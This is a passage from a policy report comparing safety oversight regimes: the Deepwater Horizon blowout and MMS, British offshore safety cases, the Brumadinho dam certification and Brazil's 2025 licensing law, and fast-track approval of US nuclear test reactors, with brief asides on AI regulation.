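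The Commission found that MMS, which regulated drilling safety, also had a financial incentive to promote drilling because it collected the government's oil revenue. It also found that the agency lacked the resources, training and petroleum engineering experience to oversee deepwater work. Producing deepwater wells in the Gulf increased from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009, while the number of inspectors went from 55 to 58 over roughly two decades.

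It is less clear that better regulation would have prevented the blowout. The Commission blamed it mainly on management failures at BP, Transocean and Halliburton, the cement contractor, and its chief counsel found no evidence that ethical lapses at MMS played a part. The government's own investigation found "no evidence" that MMS regulations were a cause. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, objected in *Government Report on Deepwater Horizon Spill Fails to Recognize Its Own Responsibility* (2011) that the investigators had also admitted the rules needed strengthening in several areas.

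The categorical exclusion probably had less effect on whether the blowout happened than on how much damage it did. An environmental study would have examined where the oil might go and how BP would stop it, but not whether the cement would hold. Of nine risky decisions that the chief counsel listed, seven saved time and only one, the deep plug, is marked as approved by MMS. If MMS had taken the possibility of a spill of 162,000 barrels a day seriously, it might still have required equipment to cap the well or assigned more than one engineer to the permits.

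### The British safety case

Britain had already rebuilt its offshore safety system after a deadlier accident. On July 6, 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that another shift had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that government inspections had been too superficial to test the platform's safety. It recommended moving oversight away from the energy ministry, which also promoted production, and requiring each operator to present a full argument that its installation was safe.

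That document is the safety case. The operator must identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, show how it controls them, and show that it has reduced the risks as low as reasonably practicable, meaning until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The operator may not run the installation until the Health and Safety Executive, the safety regulator, accepts the case. By November 1995 every British installation had an accepted one. This is full approval, although the operator writes the argument. The burden of proof is on the operator, which must find the dangers itself, whereas MMS checked a design against a list of rules and nobody was responsible for a danger missing from the list.

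Even in Britain, individual wells go through a lighter process. The operator notifies the regulator, normally at least 21 days before drilling, and has an independent examiner check the design. The examiner can work for the same company if they are sufficiently separate from the people in charge of the well.

The best comparative evidence favours Europe. From 2004 to 2009, the rate of deaths per hour worked offshore was more than four times higher in US waters than in European ones, even though many of the same companies worked in both, according to *Safety is not proprietary*, a chapter of the Oil Spill Commission's final report. But most fatal accidents offshore kill one or two people, so the figures are weak evidence about rare disasters, and Europe and the Gulf differ in more than regulation.

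Safety cases have a more mixed record on blowouts. In December 2009, four months before the Macondo blowout, a Transocean crew in the British North Sea had a very similar failure when a barrier that had passed its test gave way while they were replacing mud with seawater. The crew closed the well in time, but Transocean did not pass the lesson on to the Deepwater Horizon's crew. Australia also used safety cases, yet its Montara well blew out in August 2009 and leaked for more than ten weeks. A separate regulator oversaw the well itself and relied heavily on the operator.

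A safety case can also end up confirming what everyone already believes. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the work a box-ticking exercise and traced much of the failure to an assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. MMS had made the same inference about deepwater wells. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that asking people to make the case for safety encourages them to look for supporting evidence, when they should be looking for ways the system could fail. The remedy is a regulator with enough expertise to challenge the safety case, which is expensive. Outsiders can seldom help because British safety cases are not normally published.

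### American reforms after 2010

The Interior Department broke up MMS, and by October 2011 separate bodies handled leasing, safety and revenue. New rules required negative pressure tests and made operators submit their test procedures in advance. In August 2010 the department restricted its use of categorical exclusions for deepwater drilling while it reviewed them.

The Oil Spill Commission recommended an approach similar to the North Sea safety case. The department instead required each operator to write a safety management programme and have it audited, but the regulator does not have to accept the programme before drilling starts. This is closer to self-certification with third-party assessment than to the British model. The campaign group Oceana argued in *False Sense of Security* (2011) that the new rules would probably not have prevented the Macondo blowout.

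Industry, by contrast, complained that permitting had become too slow. According to a staff report by the House Oversight Committee (2012), drilling permits usually took two weeks before the spill, but afterwards the government issued no new deepwater permit until a judge ordered it to act on five by March 19, 2011. The political pressure for caution did not last. *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan's study of the reorganisation, describes how attention had begun to turn back to encouraging exploration even before BP capped the well.

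### Environmental review in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its government-wide regulations, which dated from 1978 and had required agencies to assess potentially catastrophic effects even when their probability was low. That July, federal agencies rewrote their own review procedures, and many replaced binding rules with guidance. Congress also let developers pay 125 percent of a review's estimated cost for a faster deadline of 180 days for an assessment or one year for an impact statement. *Regulatory Fireworks* (2025), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, warned that understaffed agencies might struggle to meet these deadlines.

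The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act then made a much larger change. The Senate passed it by 63 votes to 32 on November 19, 2026, and the House passed it on December 1. President Trump signed it on December 3, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). Besides its nuclear licensing title, the Act makes several changes to environmental review that bear on what went wrong at Macondo.

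Agencies may now combine several categorical exclusions to cover one project, and can more easily adopt exclusions that other agencies created, according to National Law Review's *Diving into BAAJA* (2026). Combining exclusions is risky because activities that are harmless separately may be harmful together. When an agency adopts another's exclusion, different officials apply it, possibly to cases its creators didn't have in mind. The 1986 exclusion had already come to cover such cases within a single agency as drilling moved into deeper water. However, the Act requires a public database of all exclusions, which should make it easier to spot old ones that no longer fit.

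Agencies may also rely on a broad environmental study for ten years instead of five, according to Foley & Lardner's *Congress Passes BAAJA* (2026). MMS's studies were only two years old when it used them for Macondo, so their age was not the problem, but a longer period allows more time for new technology to make a study's assumptions outdated.

Mistakes have become harder to correct after approval. Challengers have 150 days to sue, and a court that finds the environmental review defective must normally send it back to be corrected while the project goes ahead. Agencies also generally may not revoke or reopen a permit. Exceptions include acting against urgent and substantial harm based on information the original review did not consider, but the agency must prove in court that an exception applies.

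Supporters say slow permits are holding up valuable projects, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright put the total at more than a trillion dollars, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. Jared Huffman, the senior Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, called the Act the most sweeping rollback of environmental protections in modern history. Both could be right, since most excluded projects will be harmless and the savings real. But the Act makes the first classification matter more, because an agency that wrongly excludes a dangerous project now has fewer chances to correct the error before the project does damage.

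## Brazil: dam safety certificates and simplified mining licences

Brazil required an engineer from outside the mining company to certify that its dams were safe. This was stricter than letting Boeing's own employees judge its designs, or letting MMS rule out a major spill before anyone had looked at the site. In September 2018 an outside firm certified Dam I at the Córrego do Feijão iron ore mine, near the town of Brumadinho in the state of Minas Gerais. Four months later the dam collapsed and killed 270 people.

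In December 2018 the state had also approved an expansion of the mine through a shortened licensing process. After the collapse, critics blamed both the safety certificate and the licence. The evidence against the certificate is much stronger, but the licence matters too, because Brazil's Congress has since made simplified licences available nationwide.

### How the dam certificates worked

A tailings dam holds back the wet waste that remains after a mine separates out the ore. Work on Dam I, which belonged to the mining company Vale, began in 1976. The dam was raised in stages to about 86 metres by the upstream method, in which each new level rests partly on waste already in the reservoir. This method is cheap, but the dam's strength then depends on the waste beneath it. Loose, wet waste can suddenly lose its strength and flow like a liquid, a process called liquefaction. In November 2015,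 another upstream dam in Minas Gerais, owned by a company that was half Vale's, failed this way and killed 19 people.

Twice a year, dam owners had to send the federal mining regulator a declaration that each dam was stable. For dams that threatened many people, an outside firm had to prepare one of the two declarations. The regulator could shut a dam that had no valid declaration, but it had about 35 inspectors for nearly 800 tailings dams and could not redo the engineering, so in practice it accepted the signed declarations.

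The owner chose and paid the firm. Europe's notified bodies, and the licensed verifiers that one United States bill would create for AI, raise the same question of independence.

### Why TÜV SÜD signed

Engineers express a dam's stability as a factor of safety, which is its strength divided by the load on it. A dam at 1.0 is on the point of failing. The waste keeps more of its strength if the water inside has time to drain as the load shifts, but weakens abruptly in an undrained failure, so the factor depends on drainage. Brazil's technical standard set a minimum of 1.5 for the drained case and left the undrained minimum to the engineer's judgement.

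In late 2017 Potamos, a Brazilian consultancy, calculated an undrained safety factor of about 1.06 for Dam I. Specialists whom Vale had invited to a seminar on its dams recommended at least 1.3. Prosecutors say that Potamos was unwilling to certify the dam with a factor that low, and that Vale gave the job to the German inspection company TÜV SÜD instead.

TÜV SÜD's engineers had the same doubts. In May 2018 one of them wrote to colleagues that the dam would probably fall short of 1.3 and that, strictly speaking, they could not sign, but that not signing would halt the whole mine. The engineer expected Vale to press them for an answer anyway. According to a BBC investigation reported by Fox News (2019), TÜV SÜD changed its certification process after acknowledging in such emails that the dam was unlikely to pass.

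The finished audit put the undrained factor at 1.09, and TÜV SÜD accepted it by adopting 1.05 as the minimum. World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019) notes that the stability analysis depended on unreliable water pressure readings, and that none of the instruments for measuring ground movement was correctly installed. At 1.09, a dam fails if its true strength is 8 percent below the estimate, compared with 23 percent at 1.3. With data this poor, an error of 8 percent was entirely possible.

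TÜV SÜD disclosed some of the dam's problems. Its report included pictures of cracks in the drainage channels and recommended a system to detect tiny soil movements, according to Insurance Journal (2019). It suggested 17 improvements in all, which Vale says it made. But the declaration gave only a yes or no, which, as BTW Media points out, did not show how narrow the safety margins were. TÜV SÜD later said the declaration described the dam's condition when the firm sent it to Vale.

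### What Vale knew

World Mine Tailings Failures' *Brumadinho Engineering History* traces the dam's design and drainage problems back to 1993 and concludes that engineers wrongly affirmed its stability year after year.

The Chemical Engineer's *Vale knew Brazil dam was unstable more than a decade before collapse* describes the last attempt to repair the dam. In 2018 Vale was drilling horizontal drains to lower the water level inside it. The fifteenth drain fractured part of the embankment, and water carrying fine waste seeped out of the slope. Vale stopped drilling and decided to dismantle the dam instead. Outside consultants thought this would not improve its stability in the short term, and there was evidence that the preparatory work could weaken it. Vale did not discuss temporary reinforcement or move its offices from below the dam.

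In internal documents, Vale estimated that the dam had a 1 in 5,000 chance of collapsing each year, twice the maximum its own guidelines tolerated. It also estimated that a collapse would cost 1.5 billion dollars and could kill more than 100 people. On those figures, Vale's expected loss was 300,000 dollars a year, which is tiny compared with the cost of closing a large mine. Vale probably greatly underestimated both the chance and the cost of a collapse. In 2021 it agreed to a settlement with the state worth 37.7 billion reais, about 7 billion dollars.

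According to Mining Technology, Vale replied that no known report, audit or study had mentioned an imminent risk of collapse, and that local and foreign specialists had attested to the dam's stability. The company was now using a certificate meant to protect people living and working below the dam as its main defence.

### The collapse and the prosecutions

The dam gave way at about 12:28 pm on January 25, 2019. About 9.7 million cubic metres of waste, roughly three quarters of the dam's contents, escaped in less than five minutes and buried the mine's offices and canteen at lunchtime.

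*Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019) concluded that the waste had liquefied because slow internal deformation and heavy rain had weakened a dam that was already barely stable. Vale's lawyers had hired the panel. A research centre at the Polytechnic University of Catalonia later studied the failure for federal prosecutors and attributed it to a borehole that contractors were drilling into the dam at the time. In either case, the dam had almost no safety margin left.

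Peter Robertson, who chaired the panel, said that Vale knew about the high water level but was less aware that iron had bonded the waste together and made it brittle (Claims Journal, 2019). A competent, honest auditor could have missed the brittleness, but one who insisted on a safety factor of 1.3 would have refused to sign even without knowing about the iron.

Both houses of Congress held inquiries in 2019. The committee in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, recommended indicting Vale, TÜV SÜD and 22 people for crimes that included intentional homicide. In January 2020 state prosecutors charged 11 people from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD with homicide, and both companies with environmental crimes. They alleged that the companies had colluded to conceal the dam's condition. After a long dispute over jurisdiction, a federal court took up the case in 2023. The US Securities and Exchange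 Commission sued Vale in 2022, alleging that it had obtained fraudulent stability certificates and misled investors. Vale settled the following year.

In the doctoral thesis *Vale's industrial disaster in Brumadinho* (University of São Paulo, 2023), Botelho looks beyond the individuals and blames political, legislative, financial and organisational decisions that seemed good in the short term.

The federal regulator banned upstream dams in February 2019 and later that year set 1.3 as the lowest acceptable undrained factor of safety, which removed the discretion that TÜV SÜD had used. Minas Gerais's environment secretariat, Semad, also banned upstream dams and ordered owners to dismantle existing ones in *Resolução nº 2.784* (2019). A 2020 federal law added a ban on new dams where people live too close for rescuers to reach them in time.

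Owners still hire and pay their auditors, but the auditors became much more cautious. Four days after the collapse, police arrested two TÜV SÜD engineers. At the next deadline, in March 2019, the regulator closed 56 dams whose owners had not shown them to be stable. Stricter criteria explain some of the closures, but auditors' fear of prison probably mattered too.

### The merged licence of December 2018

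Mines in Brazil also need environmental licences. The authority normally grants three in sequence, for location and concept, then construction, then operation, so that it can use what it learns at one stage in the next. Minas Gerais granted all three at once for the expansion of the Córrego do Feijão mine.

According to Semad's *Parecer Único Nº 0786757/2018* (2018), Vale first applied in August 2015 to combine two of the three licensing stages. After new state classification rules took effect in March 2018, it asked to switch to the route that merges all three. The secretariat's staff agreed, because the expansion was on land already disturbed by mining and because building and operating are hard to separate in work such as piling up waste. They put the project in class 4, for large size and medium polluting potential. Critics say the old rules would have put it in class 6, the highest.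 The classes are based on an activity's size and polluting potential and don't measure how likely a dam is to fail.

The review was not superficial by the usual standards. Vale had filed a full environmental impact study, officials had inspected the site several times, and the state had held a public hearing in Brumadinho. The process took more than three years, and the staff opinion was 112 pages long.

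On December 11, 2018, the state's mining council approved the licences by eight votes to one with one abstention, according to O Eco's *Expansão de mineração em Brumadinho foi aprovada com licença simplificada*. Residents had strongly opposed the expansion. IHU (2019), a Catholic university institute's news service, published a report based on the council's minutes, suggesting that the state's representatives always seemed to side with the mining company.

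The licence did not cause the collapse. It was issued only 45 days earlier, and the dam had taken no new waste since 2016. But the approved project included digging waste out of Dam I to recover the iron left in it, so the dam's stability should have been central to the review. On the day of the collapse, the secretariat answered criticism by saying an auditor had guaranteed the dam's stability. Its review therefore depended on a certificate that the applicant had bought to satisfy another authority. Three separate reviews could have relied on the same certificate, so merging them may not have made the difference.

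In 2019, Minas Gerais decided that dams must go through all three licensing stages separately. Other mining works could still be licensed in a single merged phase. In January 2022, after heavy rain, material from a waste pile at the steelmaker Vallourec's Pau Branco mine slid into a containment basin, which overflowed onto a major highway. The secretariat confirmed to IHU (2022) that the mine had been licensed through the merged route. One accident among many licences can't show that this route is more dangerous without figures for accidents at mines with three separate licences.

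### The licensing law of 2025

Brazil had no general statute on environmental licensing until August 2025, and states had developed their own rules. The new statute, Law 15.190, keeps three licences as the ordinary route but adds several lighter ones. A second law, in December, completed the rules for the special licence. The Rio Times' *Brazil Port and Grid Permit Law Faces Court* (2026) explains many of the provisions.

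| Route | What qualifies | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Maintenance and improvement of existing infrastructure; local power lines up to 138 kilovolts, among others | None in advance |
| Licence by adhesion and commitment | Projects of small or medium size with low or medium polluting potential | The authority sets conditions beforehand, and the applicant declares that it will meet them |
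| Merged licence | Cases where the authority allows two stages, or all three, in one | One or two decisions |
| Special licence | Projects that the government names as strategic, such as big ports | An impact study and a decision within one year |

The licence by adhesion and commitment is the closest to self-certification. The authority must already know the general features of the region, the usual impacts of that type of project and the necessary controls. It then publishes standard conditions, the applicant files a project description and accepts the conditions, and the authority checks a sample of the filings. ABEMA, the association of state environment agencies, denies that this is a self-declared licence, arguing that the authority has done its analysis in advance. That is a fair point about the type of project, but the applicant still declares that its own site is typical.

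Vale's 2018 expansion would have met the limit on polluting potential but exceeded the limit on size. States define both categories, so a state can make more projects eligible by changing its definitions, much as Minas Gerais changed its classes in 2018.

Lula signed the law with 63 vetoes. One of them kept projects of medium polluting potential out of the adhesion licence. His government said that without this veto, risky projects such as tailings dams could obtain simplified licences without proper technical analysis. In November 2025, Congress rejected 52 of the vetoes, according to an environment ministry count reported in *Organizações pedem suspensão da lei do licenciamento ao STF* (Pereira, 2026). Lula did not sign the restored passages, so the president of the Senate promulgated them. Congress later agreed on a list of medium-sized projects that may not use the adhesion licence, according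 to remarks recorded by the Senado Federal.

The Senate added the special licence to the bill in May 2025, through an amendment by its president, Davi Alcolumbre. In August Lula issued a provisional measure that reworked the procedure and brought it into force immediately. A government council decides twice a year which projects count as strategic, but the law has no technical definition of the term, as Diario de Pernambuco's *Lei do licenciamento ambiental entra em vigor com ações no STF* (2026) reports. Politicians control this fast track, and it may attract the large dams, ports and roads that most need a slow review.

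### The arguments and the record so far

Infrastructure and farming groups complain of bureaucracy, delay and overlapping rules, according to O Liberal's *PSOL e Articulação dos Povos Indígenas entram no STF contra nova lei*. The construction industry has petitioned the Supreme Court to uphold the whole law (CBIC, 2026).

The best argument for light routes comes from the state agencies, which went to court because they found parts of the law too strict. O Popular's *Alego se junta a entidade e aciona o STF contra lei* reports their objection that having to validate exemptions for farms diverts skilled staff from dangerous projects to simple ones. The single MMS engineer with several hundred drilling permits a year shows what can happen when an agency gives its staff too many cases. But the argument supports light routes only if the agencies spend the time they save on the dangerous projects,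 which the law doesn't guarantee.

Maria Cecília Wey de Brito of the Ekos Brasil Institute, an environmental organisation, told Diario de Pernambuco that skipping the separate stages discards information that might improve a project or stop it. The Brazilian Society for the Advancement of Science had urged Lula to veto the bill. Indigenous organisations object that one year is too short to consult the communities a strategic project affects.

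An association of mining municipalities fears that companies could use the exemption for improving existing installations to expand their mines in small steps, each too minor to need a review, according to TNOnline's *Municípios mineradores contestam no STF dispositivos da nova Lei do Licenciamento Ambiental*. This concern applies directly to Brumadinho. The remedy would be a strict rule on substantial modification that counts the steps together.

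Bahia and other states issued adhesion licences long before 2025, and their experience should settle some of this, but the evidence is thin. The important number is how often random inspections find a site that does not match its declaration, so counting licences or days saved would not be enough.

The state of Ceará changed its law so that shrimp farms could get simplified licences without submitting any documents, according to Dino (2024), a Supreme Court justice's written vote. This suggests that states may drop the safeguards that make self-declaration workable. Verification has also lagged in Brazil's national land registry, where farmers have declared their own boundaries and protected vegetation since 2012. The states are supposed to check the entries, but more than a decade later they had finished only a small share. The registry is not a licence, but it shows how easily officials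 fall behind when declarations take effect before anyone has verified them.

### The Supreme Court challenge

Law 15.190 took effect on February 4, 2026, when three suits against it were already before the Supreme Court. One, from the left-wing party PSOL and the main Indigenous federation, challenges about 130 provisions of Law 15.190 and 19 provisions of the law on special licences. A fourth case asks the court to declare Law 15.190 valid. Justice Alexandre de Moraes is in charge of all four.

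The court postponed the cases from August to an online session from November 27 to December 4, in which the justices would post written votes without debating. ABRAMPA, the association of environmental prosecutors, asked for an open session and a public hearing in its statement *STF vai decidir se lei que enfraquece o licenciamento ambiental é constitucional* (2026). On November 24, a group of 312 prosecutors wrote to the court asking it to strike down provisions including automatic renewal of licences and the exclusion of indirect and cumulative effects from assessments. The court took the cases off the agenda without setting a new date, according to Linkezine's *Mais de 300 membros do Ministério Público pedem ao STF suspensão* (2026).

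Some precedent supports the challengers. In December, two environmental lawyers who favour faster licences for power lines argued that past Supreme Court rulings cast serious doubt on extending the adhesion licence to medium-pollution activities.

On December 2, 2026, the court voted six to three to uphold a 2019 law that lets low-risk businesses such as hairdressers open without a permit and treats some applications as approved if officials miss the deadline. The Rio Times' *Brazil Court Backs Easier Business Permits* (2026) reports that the leading opinion excluded environmental licences from this automatic approval because they need an explicit decision. Justice Flávio Dino wanted to base that limit on the constitution so that Congress could not remove it later, but the majority did not go that far. An adhesion licence does end in a formal decision, so the ruling leaves open whether a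 decision based mainly on the applicant's word is enough. The 2025 law remains in force while that question is undecided.

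## United States: faster approval for new nuclear reactors

Some companies that want to test a new kind of nuclear reactor in the United States can now choose which agency judges them, whereas in Brazil the same agencies grant both the simplified and the full licences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent body, licenses commercial reactors after a long public review. Since May 2025 the Department of Energy, which also promotes nuclear power, has been authorising privately built test reactors under its own internal rules, which it has cut by about two thirds.

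### How the NRC licenses a reactor

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress then split the agency and gave its regulatory role to the NRC. Five commissioners run the NRC for staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Applicants must give the NRC reasonable assurance that their plants will adequately protect the public.

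A company can follow the traditional two steps, a construction permit and later an operating licence, or apply for a combined licence that covers both, as POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains. It can also ask the NRC to approve a site or certify a design in advance. NRC staff check that the application is complete enough to review, then examine possible accidents and environmental effects and send the company rounds of written questions. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reviews the safety analysis, and the NRC holds a hearing before it decides. The company pays a little over 300 dollars an hour for the staff's time.

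Getting a reactor design approved can be slow and expensive. NuScale Power applied at the end of 2016 for certification of a small modular reactor, a type that factories can build in pieces. The certification took effect in February 2023, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023). NuScale has put the cost of preparing its application at more than 500 million dollars. Each plant that uses a certified design still needs its own licence.

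Construction usually takes longer than licensing. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for two new reactors in 2008 and had their licence in 2012, but the second reactor entered service only in 2024, after the cost had more than doubled to over 30 billion dollars. Licensing took about a quarter of those 16 years. *Fast-Track For Nuclear Reactors* (2026), a Freedom Bunker blog article, cites a higher estimate from Scientific American that permitting takes about 40 percent of the decade needed for a new plant. The article also reports that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, won the first NRC permit for a small modular reactor in September 2026, 16 months after applying. The utility still needs an operating licence.

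### The Energy Department's hazard categories

The NRC regulates commercial reactors, while the Energy and Defense departments can regulate non-commercial ones such as defence facilities and demonstration projects (American Nuclear Society, *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD*, 2026). The Energy Department uses a "graded approach", requiring deeper safety analysis and stronger safeguards where the hazard is greater.

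Its regulations sort nuclear facilities into three categories by how far serious harm from an accident could spread. In Category 3 the harm would stay close to the accident, in Category 2 it could affect other parts of the site, and in Category 1 it could reach people outside. The department's 1992 standard turned these descriptions into amounts of material. A building with at least 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 was in Category 3. It moved to Category 2 at 900 grams, or at 450 grams if a chain reaction was possible. Reactors producing more than 20 megawatts of heat went into Category 1.

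The operator proposes the category. For all three categories, it must also write a documented safety analysis, which identifies possible accidents and the controls against them. The department must approve this analysis before the facility runs and, for new facilities, must approve a preliminary version before construction. Buildings below Category 3 don't need this analysis.

Officials can check grams of plutonium far more easily than Boeing's assumption about how fast a pilot would react, so an operator has less room to argue its way into a lower category. AI has no comparable unit, which is a problem for proposals to rate models on a similar scale. Officials still choose the thresholds. The part of the department that runs the weapons laboratories later used newer estimates of radiation doses to raise the lowest limit for plutonium from 8.4 to 38.6 grams. A laboratory building at Los Alamos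 could then hold more than four times as much plutonium while staying below Category 3.

### The executive orders of May 2025

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed several orders on nuclear power. One of them, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and on applications to keep existing reactors running within a year. To enforce these deadlines, the NRC must cap the hourly fees it collects, so applicants stop paying if a review runs too long. Trump also ordered the NRC to cut staff, although its licensing teams could grow, and to shrink its advisory committee to the legal minimum. The NRC must also weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety.

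Trump justified the order by pointing to the lack of new plants. Of the reactors that the NRC had authorised since 1978, only the two at Vogtle had entered commercial operation, whereas 133 of those authorised in the previous 24 years were completed. His suggestion that the NRC prolonged reviews to collect more fees is unconvincing, because Congress sets the NRC's budget and the fees mainly repay it. Slow growth in electricity demand and construction cost overruns also explain much of the decline. But complaints about slow licensing predate this administration and come from both parties. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2024) reported that groups across the political spectrum had recommended ways to speed up the NRC, with little result.

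Another order, published in the Federal Register as *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025), told the Energy Secretary to start a pilot programme and "approve at least three reactors", a minimum Trump set before any company had applied. The goal was for each to reach criticality, meaning a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026, the country's 250th birthday.

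The legal basis for bypassing the NRC is the reactors' purpose. A 1974 law requires an NRC licence for a demonstration reactor meant to prove a design suitable for commercial use. Trump found that the pilot reactors would only establish "fundamental technological viability", so the department could authorise them itself as long as it had enough control over them and they sold no power.

The companies' own descriptions don't fit this well. Matt Loszak, chief executive of Aalo Atomics, said its test reactor had the same full-scale core components as its commercial one and "paves the way" for powering data centres. Bill text from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee would remove the problem by deleting the 1974 law's two paragraphs on demonstration reactors.

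### Four reactors by July 4

In August 2025 the department selected 11 projects for the pilot. About 30 experts and a dozen staff on loan from the NRC reviewed them, and in November the department asked universities for volunteers to help, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's rush to build nuclear reactors across the U.S. raises safety worries* (2025).

The Department of Energy (2026) announced on July 6 that four reactors had reached criticality. The dates and sites below come from POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026).

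| Company and reactor | Critical on | Site | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antares Nuclear, Mark-0 | June 4 | Idaho National Laboratory | Pilot |
| Valar Atomics, Ward 250 | June 18 | San Rafael Energy Lab, Utah | Pilot |
| Deployable Energy, Unity | June 30 | Idaho National Laboratory | Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, a separate initiative |
| Aalo Atomics, Critical Test Reactor | July 4, at 12:20 am | Idaho National Laboratory | Pilot |

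The pilot alone therefore met its target of three less than a day before the deadline. Aalo had broken ground only eight months earlier, which is extremely fast for a reactor.

Reaching criticality is much easier than generating power safely. Aalo and Deployable Energy ran their tests at zero power, so the chain reaction sustained itself but produced almost no heat. Radioactive products build up in the fuel while a reactor runs at power, and they keep releasing heat after it shuts down. This heat melted part of the core at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. A reactor that has run only at zero power contains very little of these products, so the tests gave almost no information about the most serious accidents. Aalo still has to test its sodium cooling system, reach full power and generate electricity.

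### The department's rewritten safety rules

While the companies were building, the department rewrote the directives, known as orders, that govern its reactors. The orders cover subjects from accident investigations to armed guards, and the department can change them without public comment. According to NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026), the department shared the new versions with the companies but not with the public. It had cut more than 750 pages, leaving about a third of the original length.

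The length alone proves little, since a short rule can be as strict as a long one. Some of the changes of substance are clearer:

- The orders no longer require operators to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle close to the one British offshore operators must follow.
- An operator no longer has to name an engineer responsible for each critical safety system.
- Seven security directives with more than 500 pages became one order of 23 pages, without the detailed rules on firearms training, emergency drills and guards' working hours.
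- Discharging radioactive material into public sewers, which the old text prohibited with a few exceptions, "should be avoided".

The department replied that it had removed only unnecessary requirements and that safety would not suffer. Kathryn Huff, who led the department's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, thinks regulators have often applied the radiation principle too strictly and that it deserves another look. But she called the changes "very clearly a loosening" that the public should have been able to debate.

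The cuts may also not save time. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman, pointed out that detailed rules tell companies how to comply. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, worried that companies following the looser text on discharges might break other laws, such as the Clean Water Act.

The department published the orders in February 2026 in response to a freedom of information request, a month after NPR's first report (NPR, *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public*, 2026). That month it also used a categorical exclusion to exempt the new reactors from environmental review (NPR, 2026), as MMS had done for Macondo.

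Each company in the pilot also has a "Concierge Team" to speed up its application. The team reports directly to the Energy Secretary, whom Trump had ordered to approve three reactors. The department says the teams have no authority over its safety reviewers. This is only partly reassuring, because managers at Boeing could pressure the FAA's representatives without formal authority over their decisions.

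### Moving from one regulator to the other

If two agencies can approve similar reactors, a company that expects the stricter one to refuse or take years can apply to the other, so a refusal is less likely to stop a project. The stricter agency also comes under pressure to relax its rules, because companies and politicians can cite the faster one as proof that long reviews are unnecessary.

Oklo, a reactor company in California, is the clearest example. In 2022 the NRC rejected its application to build and operate a small reactor called Aurora, citing "significant information gaps" about possible accidents and the classification of safety systems. Oklo could have resubmitted but never did. In 2025 the Energy Department accepted three Oklo reactors into the pilot, including a test version of the rejected design. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had been on Oklo's board until he took office.

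This doesn't prove that Oklo was avoiding scrutiny. The NRC rejected Oklo's application because it lacked information, not because it found the design unsafe. Oklo told NPR that it had won its places in an open competition, had never stopped its safety analyses, and would seek an NRC licence to operate the first Aurora. Valar has gone further by joining a lawsuit challenging the NRC's authority over small reactors.

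A company still needs an NRC licence to sell electricity, so switching regulators would gain it little if the NRC then reviewed its design from scratch. Trump's order directed the NRC to create a fast route for designs that the Energy or Defense departments had tested, and to review only the risks from the new commercial use, "rather than revisiting risks that have already been addressed".

The NRC's version leaves the agency more discretion. Applicants could already use analysis and testing, or a prototype, to show that the safety features of innovative designs worked. In April 2026, *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy* proposed a third option, which would let applicants cite an earlier authorisation and successful tests. The final rule followed on October 22. Applicants must identify any difference in design, site or hazards between the demonstration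 reactor and the commercial plant, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

The dispute is over how much the NRC will check for itself. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency says nothing in the rule lets it "forego an independent review". But the NRC wrote in April that it expected not to repeat technical reviews of the same scope. Its draft guidance would let staff adjust the "focus and depth" of their work, according to National Law Review's *The NRC Seeks Public Comment by May 18 on Interim Guidance* (2026).

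Both statements can be true if NRC staff read the department's analysis critically and redo the parts that look weak. If they only confirm that the analysis exists, the NRC will repeat the mistake officials in Minas Gerais made when they relied on Vale's stability certificate. Beyond Nuclear and NIRS (2026), which oppose nuclear power, argued that the proposal broke several laws, including the Atomic Energy Act. The final guidance took effect on November 23, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026), so the route has no track record yet.

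### Pressure on the NRC

The NRC is also changing its ordinary approval routes. Part 53, its new optional framework for advanced reactors, took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026). More of Part 53's requirements specify safety results to achieve, while the older rules assume a particular kind of reactor. That month the NRC also adopted general environmental findings that apply to many new plants, in its *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for Licensing of New Nuclear Reactors* (2026). It plans a separate framework for microreactors.

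On July 1 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a 553-page overhaul with 17 sets of changes. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said it would "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". He expected the commissioners to take up the final version around the end of the year or early in 2027, although Trump's deadline for the whole rewrite was November 23.

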